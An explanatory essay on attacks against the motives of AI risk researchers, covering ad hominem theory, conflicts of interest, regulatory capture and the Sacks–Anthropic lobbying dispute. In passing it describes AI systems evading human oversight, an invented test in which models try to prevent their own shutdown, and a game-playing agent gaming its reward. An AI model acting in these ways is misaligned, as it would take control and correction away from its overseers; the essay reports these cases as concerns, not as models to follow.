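# Attacks on the motives of AI risk researchers: whether they persuade and how to answer them

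## What is an attack on a researcher's motives?

An attack on a researcher's motives, or motive-based attack, is a reply that casts doubt on a claim by pointing to what the speaker stands to gain from it. People who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often face such replies. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an autumn 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander lists and rejects the usual accusations: that AI companies are advertising their product, drawing attention away from present harms, or seeking rules that would shut out their rivals.

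An AI risk researcher is anyone who studies or publicly warns of severe harm from advanced AI, whether at a university, at a nonprofit or inside an AI company. Much of their worry is about loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where people can regain it only by accepting extreme losses or not at all. This could happen passively, as people hand over important decisions because competitors do so or because they trust the machines, or actively, through systems that work around or against human oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes this distinction from an earlier edition of the same report. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the news agency AFP an example of the active kind.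 He said a future AI might make and spread new pathogens if it found humans in its way (Gulf News, *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*).

Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. In the same article, Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the AI company Anthropic, puts the risk at more than 10 percent over the next decade, while Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific". Someone outside the field can hardly settle the matter by going through the evidence. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) write in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* that people who cannot judge what is true ask whom to believe instead. An attack on a researcher's motives gives them a reason not to believe that researcher.

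### Ad hominem and its variants

Logicians class an attack on someone's motives as a kind of ad hominem (Latin for "to the person"), a response to a claim that attacks the person who made it. For centuries the phrase referred to a respectable form of argument, one based on premises that the opponent had already granted. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* traces the present meaning to logic textbooks of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

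Textbooks now usually recognise three variants. The abusive variant attacks the speaker's character or competence. *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002), which reports experiments by the argumentation theorist Frans van Eemeren and colleagues, includes a dialogue in which someone says that a Ford drives better and is told that he doesn't know the first thing about cars. The circumstantial variant attacks the speaker's interests or motives. In another dialogue from the experiments, someone recommends Stelcom as the only contractor able to improve the Dutch dikes and is told that his father-in-law owns the company. Tu quoque, Latin for "you too", is a charge of inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of a neighbour who tells us to exercise regularly but doesn't exercise herself. Researchers at AI companies are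 especially open to this charge, since they warn of a technology they are helping to build.

Motive-based attacks belong to the circumstantial variant. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* (Lillo-Unglaube, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, 2014) quotes van Eemeren and colleagues, who define this variant as an indirect attack that works by "casting suspicion on their motives". The borders are not sharp. Calling a researcher a liar is abuse, and saying that her salary gives her a reason to exaggerate is circumstantial, but a hostile speaker will often do both at once. The circumstantial variant is also somewhat wider than the motive-based attack. Hitchcock includes allegations of dogmatic bias, so saying that AI risk researchers belong to a movement with fixed beliefs would count, even though it doesn't mention anything they gain.

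The textbook view is that such an attack is a fallacy, an argument that seems better than it is. A study finding that a factory's pollution is within the law may be sound even if the factory's owners paid for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a claim does not deserve rejection merely because it suits the person who makes it. Hitchcock agrees that nobody can refute a position in this way but denies that real speakers try to. He argues that they are warning the audience to be on its guard, which is legitimate. One of his cases is a 2005 public talk by Howard Barker, a Canadian cloud physicist, who showed a slide saying that people with much to lose from new policies were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock later suggested to him that the slide was a warning to scrutinise the critics' arguments, and Barker agreed warmly. But the case does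 not fully support Hitchcock's account, because when Barker first explained the slide, during questions after the talk, he said that the critics had no scientific interest in the truth. An audience that heard this might well have stopped listening to the critics altogether.

Van Eemeren and colleagues fault personal attacks for that effect. In their theory, pragma-dialectics, they judge each move in an argument by whether it helps to resolve the disagreement on its merits. Their first rule, the freedom rule, forbids either party to prevent the other from advancing or doubting a standpoint. A personal attack can break this rule by discrediting the opponent as someone worth arguing with. But they do not condemn every personal attack. In one example of a very rude but acceptable reply, a scientist declares his own integrity impeccable, and the other speaker answers that the scientist has twice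 been caught tampering with results. The scientist's record was relevant because he had made his honesty the subject. It is harder to tell when a motive is relevant in less obvious cases, and there are separate tests for that.

### Conflicts of interest and regulatory capture

Attacks on the motives of AI risk researchers rely on two ideas that are also used outside polemics. The first, a conflict of interest, is a stake, usually financial, that could bias what a person finds or says. The man who recommends his father-in-law's company has one. He has it even if he is right about the dikes and would have recommended the same firm had a stranger owned it, because the term describes his situation, not his motives. Whoever accuses him makes the further claim that the family connection explains his recommendation. In the same sense, an AI company's employee who holds shares in it has a conflict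 of interest, as do a nonprofit whose donors give because they fear AI and an investor who says there is nothing to fear.

Regulatory capture is the bending of regulation to serve the firms it should restrain. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define it more strictly, in a passage reproduced in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. They require that regulation turn away from the public interest and towards the industry's consistently or repeatedly, and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper which argues that hasty AI legislation may invite capture, cites a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. The choice of definition matters to anyone answering the charge, because nearly all successful lobbying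 meets Dal Bó's, while the stricter one requires an accuser to show that the public lost and that the industry caused this on purpose.

A company may want to be regulated because a costly rule can protect firms that have already paid to comply with it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, discuss the American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms stopped pushing for changes to the limits once they complied, presumably because the expense of complying kept newcomers out. A licence for AI models that only the richest developers could afford would work in the same way. Carpenter and Moss are not persuaded by the cotton case, however, because a rule may also last when legislatures are slow or the public likes it. They complain that observers are far too quick to diagnose capture from a plausible story.

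Capture can also mean too little regulation. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examined the AI industry's influence on American policy. In its 17 interviews, experts worried mainly about absent or weak rules, or rules that stress some policy goals and neglect others. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* reviewed 100 articles published around the negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits, and counted 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture. The count measures how often such accounts appear, not whether any particular law changed as a result. Researchers can therefore be accused of serving the companies whether they call for strict rules or none.

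### One warning and four replies

An invented example helps to distinguish these things. Suppose a researcher at a nonprofit institute tells an audience, "We tested four leading AI models, and in one run out of twenty they tried to prevent their own shutdown. Governments should make companies fix this before release." Four people respond.

| Kind of reply | Wording | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
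| Objection to the evidence | "You told the models to finish the task at any cost. That says little about ordinary use." | Whether the tests support the conclusion |
| Attack on competence | "You're a lawyer. You wouldn't know a shutdown attempt from a software bug." | Whether she is able to judge what she saw |
| Attack on motive | "Of course you found something. Your institute would close if its donors stopped being afraid." | Whether she is honest, or at least impartial |
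| Neutral question about funding | "Who paid for the tests, and could they have held back the results?" | Nothing yet; the answer may raise a doubt or remove one |

The objection to the evidence would be just as strong if someone else had run the tests, and she can answer it only with a point about the tests, for instance that the models did the same under milder instructions. The strength of the remarks about her training and her donors depends on how much of the claim rests on her word. If she publishes every transcript and strangers can repeat the runs, neither remark does much to weaken the figure of one in twenty. The remarks still carry more weight against her judgments, such as which runs she counted as attempts or whether the result justifies a law.

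The attack on motive combines two claims that are easily confused. The first is that the institute depends on donations from frightened people, and the second is that this explains her findings. Even if she has to concede the first, she can still reject the second. The remark about donations would also have applied equally well if her tests had been flawless, whereas the complaint about the instructions would not.

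The question about funding is on the same subject but leaves the explanation open. The answer "A public research council, and no" would mostly settle it. But the question becomes an accusation if the questioner asks it only of researchers he dislikes, or in a tone that makes clear which answer he expects.

### Relevance, fairness and persuasion

The remark about the donors raises three questions. The first is whether it is logically relevant, meaning whether it gives a reason to think the claim less likely or less well supported. The second is whether listeners find it fair, which researchers call its perceived reasonableness. The third is whether it persuades, meaning whether people who hear it believe the researcher less than they otherwise would. Writers on the subject often shift between these questions, but the answers can differ. For example, one listener may think the remark unfair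 and still become a little less sure about the shutdown tests, while another may think it fair but still believe the researcher because her transcripts are online.

The evidence is different in each case. Relevance is a question for logic and probability theory, and no survey could settle it, because many people can accept a bad argument. Pragma-dialectics makes this distinction for rules of discussion, which have problem validity if they help to resolve disagreements and conventional validity if the people who argue actually accept them. Van Eemeren and colleagues tested conventional validity by asking participants, mostly Dutch secondary-school pupils of about 17, to read short dialogues and rate the second speaker's reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Those ratings can't show whether the participants believed the first speaker any less afterwards, or whether they would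 have kept to the same standards in a quarrel of their own, a gap that *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* acknowledges in a note.

Testing whether an attack persuades people requires a different kind of experiment, in which some people see a claim with an attack, others see the claim alone, and the experimenters compare what the two groups believe. Most of these experiments have dealt with scientists in fields other than AI.

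Experimenters often measure trust in the source as well as belief in the claim. Epistemic trustworthiness is a listener's judgment of whether a source is fit to rely on for knowledge. It has three parts: expertise, integrity and benevolence, which is goodwill towards other people and society. Hendriks and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure it from 16 pairs of opposite adjectives, including competent, experienced and qualified for expertise; sincere, honest and fair for integrity; and moral, responsible and considerate for benevolence. The remark about the lawyer attacks expertise. The one about the donors mainly attacks integrity, and the pair "unselfish–selfish" fell under integrity in Hendriks and colleagues' first study, though only weakly.

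In that study, 237 people read a fictitious scientist's blog post about a drug meant to improve mental performance, then rated him. Their ratings of his integrity and benevolence were fairly closely correlated, at 0.63 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation between expertise and benevolence was weaker, at 0.37. People can evidently think a scientist is competent without thinking he means well, so an attack on his motives could do harm even when nobody questions his knowledge.

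To say how large an effect is, psychologists often use Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If people who saw no attack rate a researcher's integrity at 5.0 on average, people who saw one rate it at 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.5. By convention, that is a medium effect. If the ratings follow the usual bell curve, about 69 percent of the people who saw no attack rate the researcher's integrity higher than the average person who saw one, compared with 50 percent if the attack had no effect. A d of 0.5 does not mean that half the audience changed its mind.

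## What are AI risk researchers accused of wanting, and what are the facts?

Critics accuse AI risk researchers of wanting money, status, customers, or regulation that hurts their rivals. The accusation depends mostly on the target. Nonprofits have nothing to sell, so critics look at their donors. Staff at AI companies often own shares, and their employers lobby legislatures, so critics accuse them of seeking profit and regulatory capture. University researchers have grants and reputations at stake, but most own no shares in an AI company and have no lobbyist. We can infer little about one group's motives from facts about another. Even if Anthropic did lobby to shut out small rivals, that wouldn't explain why a professor with no stake in the company signs an open letter about extinction.

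### Money and status

Nonprofits were early targets. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections to worries about AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) cite a critic who accused the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to control AI more capable than humans, of publishing "pseudo-intellectual nonsense" to make money. The same critic thought MIRI had inspired other "half-scammy organizations", meaning the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Another critic, writing on Medium in 2017, alleged a plot by America's financial elite to take over the world.

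Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy put these accusations under the heading "Gatekeeping, Ad Hominem, Authority Bias", next to the complaint that many safety researchers don't write code. Yampolskiy's earlier paper, also called *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), sorted objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. It has no separate entry for accusations about money. The closest is the claim that AI risk researchers are uneducated, crazy or conspiracy theorists and therefore wrong, which he lists among objections to analyse in future work. By 2023 he and Ambartsoumean had answers, but none involves examining anyone's financial accounts. Both work on AI safety, so they were also defending themselves.

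Their main answer is that nobody who wanted the public's money would choose "an extremely niche, sometimes unintuitive subject" and study it for years. This is somewhat convincing for people who started early, since someone who joined MIRI when hardly anyone had heard of AI risk could probably have earned more as a programmer. It is much less convincing for people who join now, when the subject is in the news every week. The answer also assumes that the money comes from the public. An obscure cause is a poor way to raise small donations from millions of people, but it can be a very good way to raise large ones from a few billionaires who already care about it, because few other people are asking them. A researcher who took up the subject out of sincere worry may also depend on it for a salary ten years later.

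In a footnote, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also argue that AI safety can't be a significant scheme to collect money, because humanity would be better off for having considered the problem even if it turned out to be easy and every safety researcher lost their job. That is a reason to fund the research, but it doesn't show why people apply for the funding.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a hostile opinion column, goes into more detail about who pays. It names Jaan Tallinn, who donates through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Both were early investors in Anthropic. The column puts Moskovitz's spending on "AI safety advocacy" at more than $1 billion and concludes that Anthropic's owners are paying for the movement that wants to regulate it.

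The columnist doesn't give the size of either man's stake in Anthropic, separate money for lobbying from money for laboratory research, or show what share of the field's income the two men provide. Fear of AI could also explain the overlap, since someone who feared it might well give to safety nonprofits and invest in a company that promised to be careful. But if the billion-dollar figure is even roughly right, the staff of many nonprofits have a conflict of interest whatever their motives, because they know what Moskovitz worries about and their employers would struggle to replace his funding.

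The columnist also attacks Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". According to Townhall, he had worked there for no more than four months and had accepted a scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022. The first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups receive money through Tallinn's fund, and the Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before he posted. The timing suggests that Coxon planned the publicity, as people who resign in protest usually do. None of this shows that anyone paid him to leave, and resigning weeks before the company's expected stock-market listing is not an obvious way to make money.

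He did get attention. His post drew 165 million views, and within days Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency for AI. But seeking attention is weak evidence that someone is after status, because anyone who believes that AI may kill everyone will also want as large an audience as possible. Sometimes people visibly give something up to speak out. Geoffrey Hinton, the most famous academic to have given such warnings, left his job at Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the company freely, though at 75 he had less of a career to lose than a younger colleague would.

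### Selling AI by frightening people

Critics say that warnings from AI company staff are a kind of advertising, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful, and investors like powerful products.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of this accusation. At a conference in June 2023, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called talk of existential threats a diversion by the same people who put large sums into AI companies, and she questioned the credibility of anyone who switches from praising AI to warning about it. An editorial in *Nature* that year argued that such talk feeds a race between nations, which encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation. In 2024, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that such talk also lets companies look responsible and draws attention away from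 the harm they are doing now.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that investment grew enormously. A 2024 count found that funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, had risen almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that the warnings caused this. They think it more likely that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, released in late 2022, both attracted the investors and alarmed the researchers. They also point out that many academics, politicians and philanthropists without an executive's financial interests signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, so he is one of the people being accused. Their explanation is still plausible, but the warnings may have had an effect on investment that nobody has demonstrated.

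Some investors believe that the warnings are bad for business. Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) reports that one of them, Gavin Baker, criticised Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in August 2026 for turning the public against AI and so encouraging opposition to new data centres. Townhall cites a CNBC report that Anthropic would name the backlash against AI as a business risk in the filing for its stock-market listing. The warnings could still attract some people while repelling others. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) suggested that Anthropic's stance on regulation might help it recruit researchers who care about safety, even as that stance reduced its influence in Washington. But critics who say that the warnings attract money and critics who say that they drive it away can't both be right about the overall effect.

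Around 2017, years before ChatGPT, several writers suggested that Elon Musk had raised the alarm about AI to win a technological arms race or to increase sales. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that Musk had donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before one of these writers made the charge, and they think this settles the matter. I think the gift is only some evidence that he was sincere at the time, because people can give money to a cause and later find that the cause serves their interests, and Musk has kept developing AI himself.

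What company staff stand to gain from success is easy to estimate. Kahn reports that a funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion and that its revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year by August, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. At that valuation an employee with a mere thousandth of one percent of the company would own shares worth about $9.7 million:

0.00001 × $965 billion = $9.65 million

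Any ethics committee would consider a stake of that size, but it could bias an employee in either direction. The shares gain value if warnings bring in customers or raise competitors' costs, and lose value if warnings lead to a ban or to a pause in which rivals catch up. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* notes that slower development could cut Anthropic's enormous training costs but might also shrink its lead. An employee with shares therefore has a financial reason to exaggerate some dangers and play down others, and no one can tell from the size of the stake alone which the employee is doing.

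### David Sacks against Anthropic

The best-documented accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "AI czar". He had been building up to it for months. In May 2025, on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts, he said that Anthropic kept trying "to grab headlines" with the most sensational version of reasonable concerns. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, quotes him as accepting that mass unemployment and an AI beyond human control were "legitimate things to worry about", but saying that Anthropic was exaggerating them far beyond the evidence. He then moved from the evidence to the company's motives. He asked why it would do this and answered that there was "an agenda", without saying what it was.

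On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. Clark compares humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are usually a pile of clothes on a chair. But when we turn on the light with AI, he writes, we find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

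Clark gives several reasons for his fear. In 2016, at OpenAI, he and Amodei described an AI learning to play a boat-racing video game. It never finished the race, because it could score more points by circling through the same barrels, repeatedly crashing and catching fire. Clark thinks today's chatbots have the same basic problem, since their training rewards something that only roughly matches what people want. Anthropic's newest model had also shown more signs of situational awareness, meaning it sometimes behaved as if it knew it was an AI. And AI tools were already writing some of the code for their successors.

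The policy Clark recommends is fairly mild. He urges the public to force companies like his to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health and children, and publish what they know about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. He doesn't ask for a licence that would keep anyone out of the market. But a suspicious reader could point to his remark that a public crisis gives politicians "air cover for more ambitious things". He also attacks other people's motives when he says that some are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is only a tool.

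Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Pietsch (2025) reported both remarks in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Neither remark addresses the boat, the tests or any other reason Clark had given for fear.

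These accusations are easier to understand as part of a dispute about state AI laws. The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow innovation. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt", according to Axios. After it failed, the company endorsed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety practices and protects whistleblowers. No other major AI company publicly supported the bill, and OpenAI said only after it had passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

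Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder, he said Anthropic would have preferred one federal standard and backed the California bill only because Congress had produced nothing. He compared the law to the labels on food and medicine, and said simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry.

A week later, Anthropic's chief executive pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would gain nothing by harming them. He also noted that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Amodei gave a long list of ways in which Anthropic and the Trump administration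 agreed, including a $200 million defence contract. This was perhaps sensible to tell the White House, but it was irrelevant to whether Sacks was right.

The exemption is Amodei's best point, because anyone can check it in the text of the law. Disclosure rules can hardly hurt a company with $20 million in revenue if they don't apply to it. His claim about customers is weaker. Anthropic sells to startups that build on its models, but it competes with startups that train their own, and it could want those competitors to fail even as its customers flourish. Sacks's word "principally" also looks wrong after a vote of 99 to 1, although Anthropic was alone in its industry in supporting SB 53. Sacks's two remarks also didn't offer the proof of public harm and intent that Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture requires.

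Reid Hoffman, a prominent technology investor, defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Axios asked whether both sides were hypocritical, since Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles themselves, and Anthropic professed fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it.

The quarrel resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his post as AI czar. Baker said on *All-In* that several people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly denied it, and repeated the charge of regulatory capture. So far the witnesses are unnamed and Anthropic denies their account, so outsiders can't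 tell whether Amodei said it.

In a long post on X, Amodei discussed only regulation. According to Kahn, he argued that people in Silicon Valley tend to see any regulation as regulatory capture, while people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power. He called both views too simple because a rule's effect depends on what it contains. He said Anthropic tried to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it requires so much computing equipment, but he denied that only a few companies would be left.

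Sacks answered that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He argued that new models would wait for approval while China went ahead. Kahn mostly sided with Amodei on this. He wrote that San Francisco's restaurants must obey many rules and more than 3,000 of them still compete, although he granted that big chains probably find it easier to comply.

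By September Sacks was also attacking METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Amodei had called on AI companies to slow down together and to give outside evaluators desks in their offices, and he had named METR as the kind of group he meant. In a post of 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they led the field and needed nobody's permission. He also told them to "stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He didn't name the people or describe the ties, so the remark is hard to assess. He added that the companies' motives were not purely altruistic, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their products could cost them a fortune in court. This explanation doesn't fit easily with accusations of hype, because a company that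 faces ruinous liability has good reason to think the danger is real.

The next day Sacks told CBS that it made no sense for Amodei to run his company if he believed its technology would end humanity. Sacks said Amodei should explain how to make it safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it", according to Asianet Newsable. This is the tu quoque variant, which accuses Amodei of inconsistency. Sacks also said in the interview that politicians had a reason to stoke fears of AI during an election season.

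Some supporters of regulation also worry about regulatory capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks President Trump is a fool for saying that no regulation is necessary, but Noah doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What Anthropic has lobbied for

If Anthropic wanted to burden small competitors, its proposals should contain costs that small firms have to pay. In outline, this is its record.

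| When | Measure | Anthropic's position | Effect on smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Against | Would have spared firms of every size |
| September 2025 | SB 53 in California | For | Exempts firms with revenue below $500 million |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's own "Advanced AI Framework" | Proposed it | Covers only developers of very large models that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research |
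| October 2026 | Draft federal bill based on the framework | Circulated it privately in Congress | In dispute; Sacks said that it could hurt startups |

The framework's thresholds, as summarized by the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), make it hard to argue that Anthropic wants to crush two-person startups. A more careful version of the charge is that the rules hurt Anthropic's larger competitors. Townhall makes this version, arguing that a big company can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits and that the rival with the most to lose is Meta, whose open models (ones that anyone can download and run) are only about four months behind the best closed ones. But according to the same column, Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, while Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025, so Meta can afford an audit. If regulation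 hurt Meta, the more likely cause would be a rule that open models can't easily satisfy, such as a duty to keep control of a model after release. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open models, and a reader who doubts him can check each proposal for such a rule.

Anthropic does try to influence legislation. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). In the past year it also spent at least $90,000 in California to promote policies that favour data centres. That sum is small, but it paid for ordinary commercial lobbying unrelated to catastrophic risk.

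The draft bill became public on 16 October 2026, when Politico reported on it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* lists the main terms. The government could block a model only if great harm, defined as over 50 deaths or serious injuries or damage above $1 billion, was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would have to convince a federal judge. Outside evaluators would examine the companies and their models, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override certain state laws, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed "a strong federal law".

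Anthropic's draft AI bill angered many people who worry about AI. The Russian technology site iXBT reported that Scott Wiener, a California state senator, said the bill did too little to protect the public, and that others feared companies would shop around for lenient evaluators (*Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a compromise bill already before the House of Representatives. He also attacked Anthropic's motives, writing that its policy team seemed to have put the company's business interests and political risks ahead of safety. He admitted that he had not yet had time to read the bill in full.

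Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, had read the bill and was kinder. thezvi quotes him calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had offered, though it gave officials weaker emergency powers and less room to write further rules than the FRONTIER Act did. Bullock also suggested an innocent reason for limiting those powers, which is that someone who takes safety seriously might still fear a president using them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had grounds for this fear. According to CNA, the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks in June.

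On 18 October Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to revise it. He also promised to reconsider the risk thresholds and to propose measures against shopping for evaluators. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces his statement. Sacks had accused the companies of wanting an approval process to replace product liability, but Cimino said that the draft preserved the states' common law on liability. Sacks also objected that the bill set the threshold for a frontier model too low, so that it would cover much of Silicon Valley and harm startups.

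The leak therefore counts against the simplest form of the capture charge. A company that wanted to frighten the government into heavy regulation would be unlikely to draft a bill with weaker enforcement than the one Congress already had. The leak fits better with the opposite kind of capture, in which an industry gets rules it can comfortably live with. It also fits Bullock's explanation, and the bill's text doesn't show which is right.

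### Accusing the sceptics

Both sides make accusations of this kind. Yampolskiy lists conflict of interest among the reasons people doubt AI risk. He writes that many AI researchers and executives depend on unobstructed development for their careers, funding and stock options. He quotes Upton Sinclair's line that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, and cites the tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe and the oil companies that denied their part in climate change.

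The financial interest is real in several cases. Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he told reporters that he was sceptical of speculative predictions about AI. Yann LeCun, who has argued that AI won't seek control unless someone builds in the desire, ran AI research at the same company. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Baker is a professional investor. But financial interest doesn't explain everyone's doubts. Swoboda and colleagues also quote Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who considers it very unlikely that AI will destroy humanity, and Gebru, who is one of the AI companies' fiercest critics. Clark and Amodei show that a salary from an AI company doesn't reliably produce doubt either.

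The comparison with tobacco also assumes that Clegg and LeCun privately believed in the danger. Yampolskiy writes that oil companies rejected public concerns "despite knowing better". That knowledge made their denials dishonest and not just convenient. He offers no comparable evidence about Clegg or LeCun.

He does borrow a useful distinction from a 2018 paper by Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks. Intellectual sceptics want to find the truth, while politicized sceptics have some other purpose, such as protecting profits or avoiding regulation. But both kinds of sceptic can use exactly the same argument. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy seem undecided about how to use the distinction. They say in their introduction that they will "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later write that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has a hidden agenda, and suggest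 that readers look for ulterior motives on both sides.

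## When does a speaker's motive count against a claim?

Anyone who follows the advice to look for ulterior motives on both sides will soon find some. It is harder to decide how much less to believe people because of what they stand to gain.

Pragma-dialecticians judge a remark about motives by its effect on the discussion. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who wrote about ad hominem arguments, treated such a remark as a question that the speaker has to answer. Several psychologists use probability theory to work out how much weight it deserves. These accounts agree on more than their supporters tend to admit, but they disagree about some of the most common attacks on AI risk researchers.

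### Personal attacks that pragma-dialectics allows

The freedom rule forbids stopping someone from advancing a standpoint. A remark about somebody's salary doesn't literally do that, because the person has usually spoken already. Garssen (2008), in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, concedes this but argues that the attack still ends the discussion before it has properly begun. He places such attacks in the confrontation stage, in which two people establish that they disagree. They put forward reasons and test them later, in the argumentation stage.

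Garssen describes two situations in which a personal attack is legitimate. In one, somebody's character is the subject under discussion. In January 2007 the Dutch journalist Jort Kelder said on a talk show that the lawyer Bram Moszkowicz was morally wrong to represent two clients who had been enemies. In Garssen's view, Kelder broke no rule, because the attack was the standpoint he opened the discussion with. Kelder had never claimed to be an expert on the law, so Moszkowicz did break a rule when he replied the same night that Kelder was a quizmaster and pseudo-journalist who knew nothing of such affairs.

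In the other situation, speakers present themselves as authorities. Someone who says "believe me, I'm an expert" is using her expertise as a premise, so her listeners may test it, even rudely. Garssen's examples concern knowledge, such as telling a speaker that he hasn't read all those books. In a note, he extends the point to motives, because asking whether a witness or an expert is impartial seems highly relevant in court.

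As long as the researcher who found attempts to prevent shutdown in one run out of twenty presents only her tests, the remark about her institute's donors is an attempt to dismiss her. But if she adds that she has tested AI models for ten years and has never been so worried, she is asking her audience to trust her judgment, and they may reasonably ask what could have distorted it.

Sacks's reply to Clark's essay is harder to classify. The claim that Anthropic is pursuing regulatory capture is a standpoint about a company's conduct, and Sacks was as free to advance it as Kelder was to criticise the lawyer, as long as he then defended it. But he advanced it in reply to Clark's reasons for fear, and it was no more an answer to them than "quizmaster" was to Kelder's criticism. Garssen's test depends on who spoke first and about what. On social media, where nearly every post responds to an earlier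 one, an attacker can always say that he was starting a new discussion.

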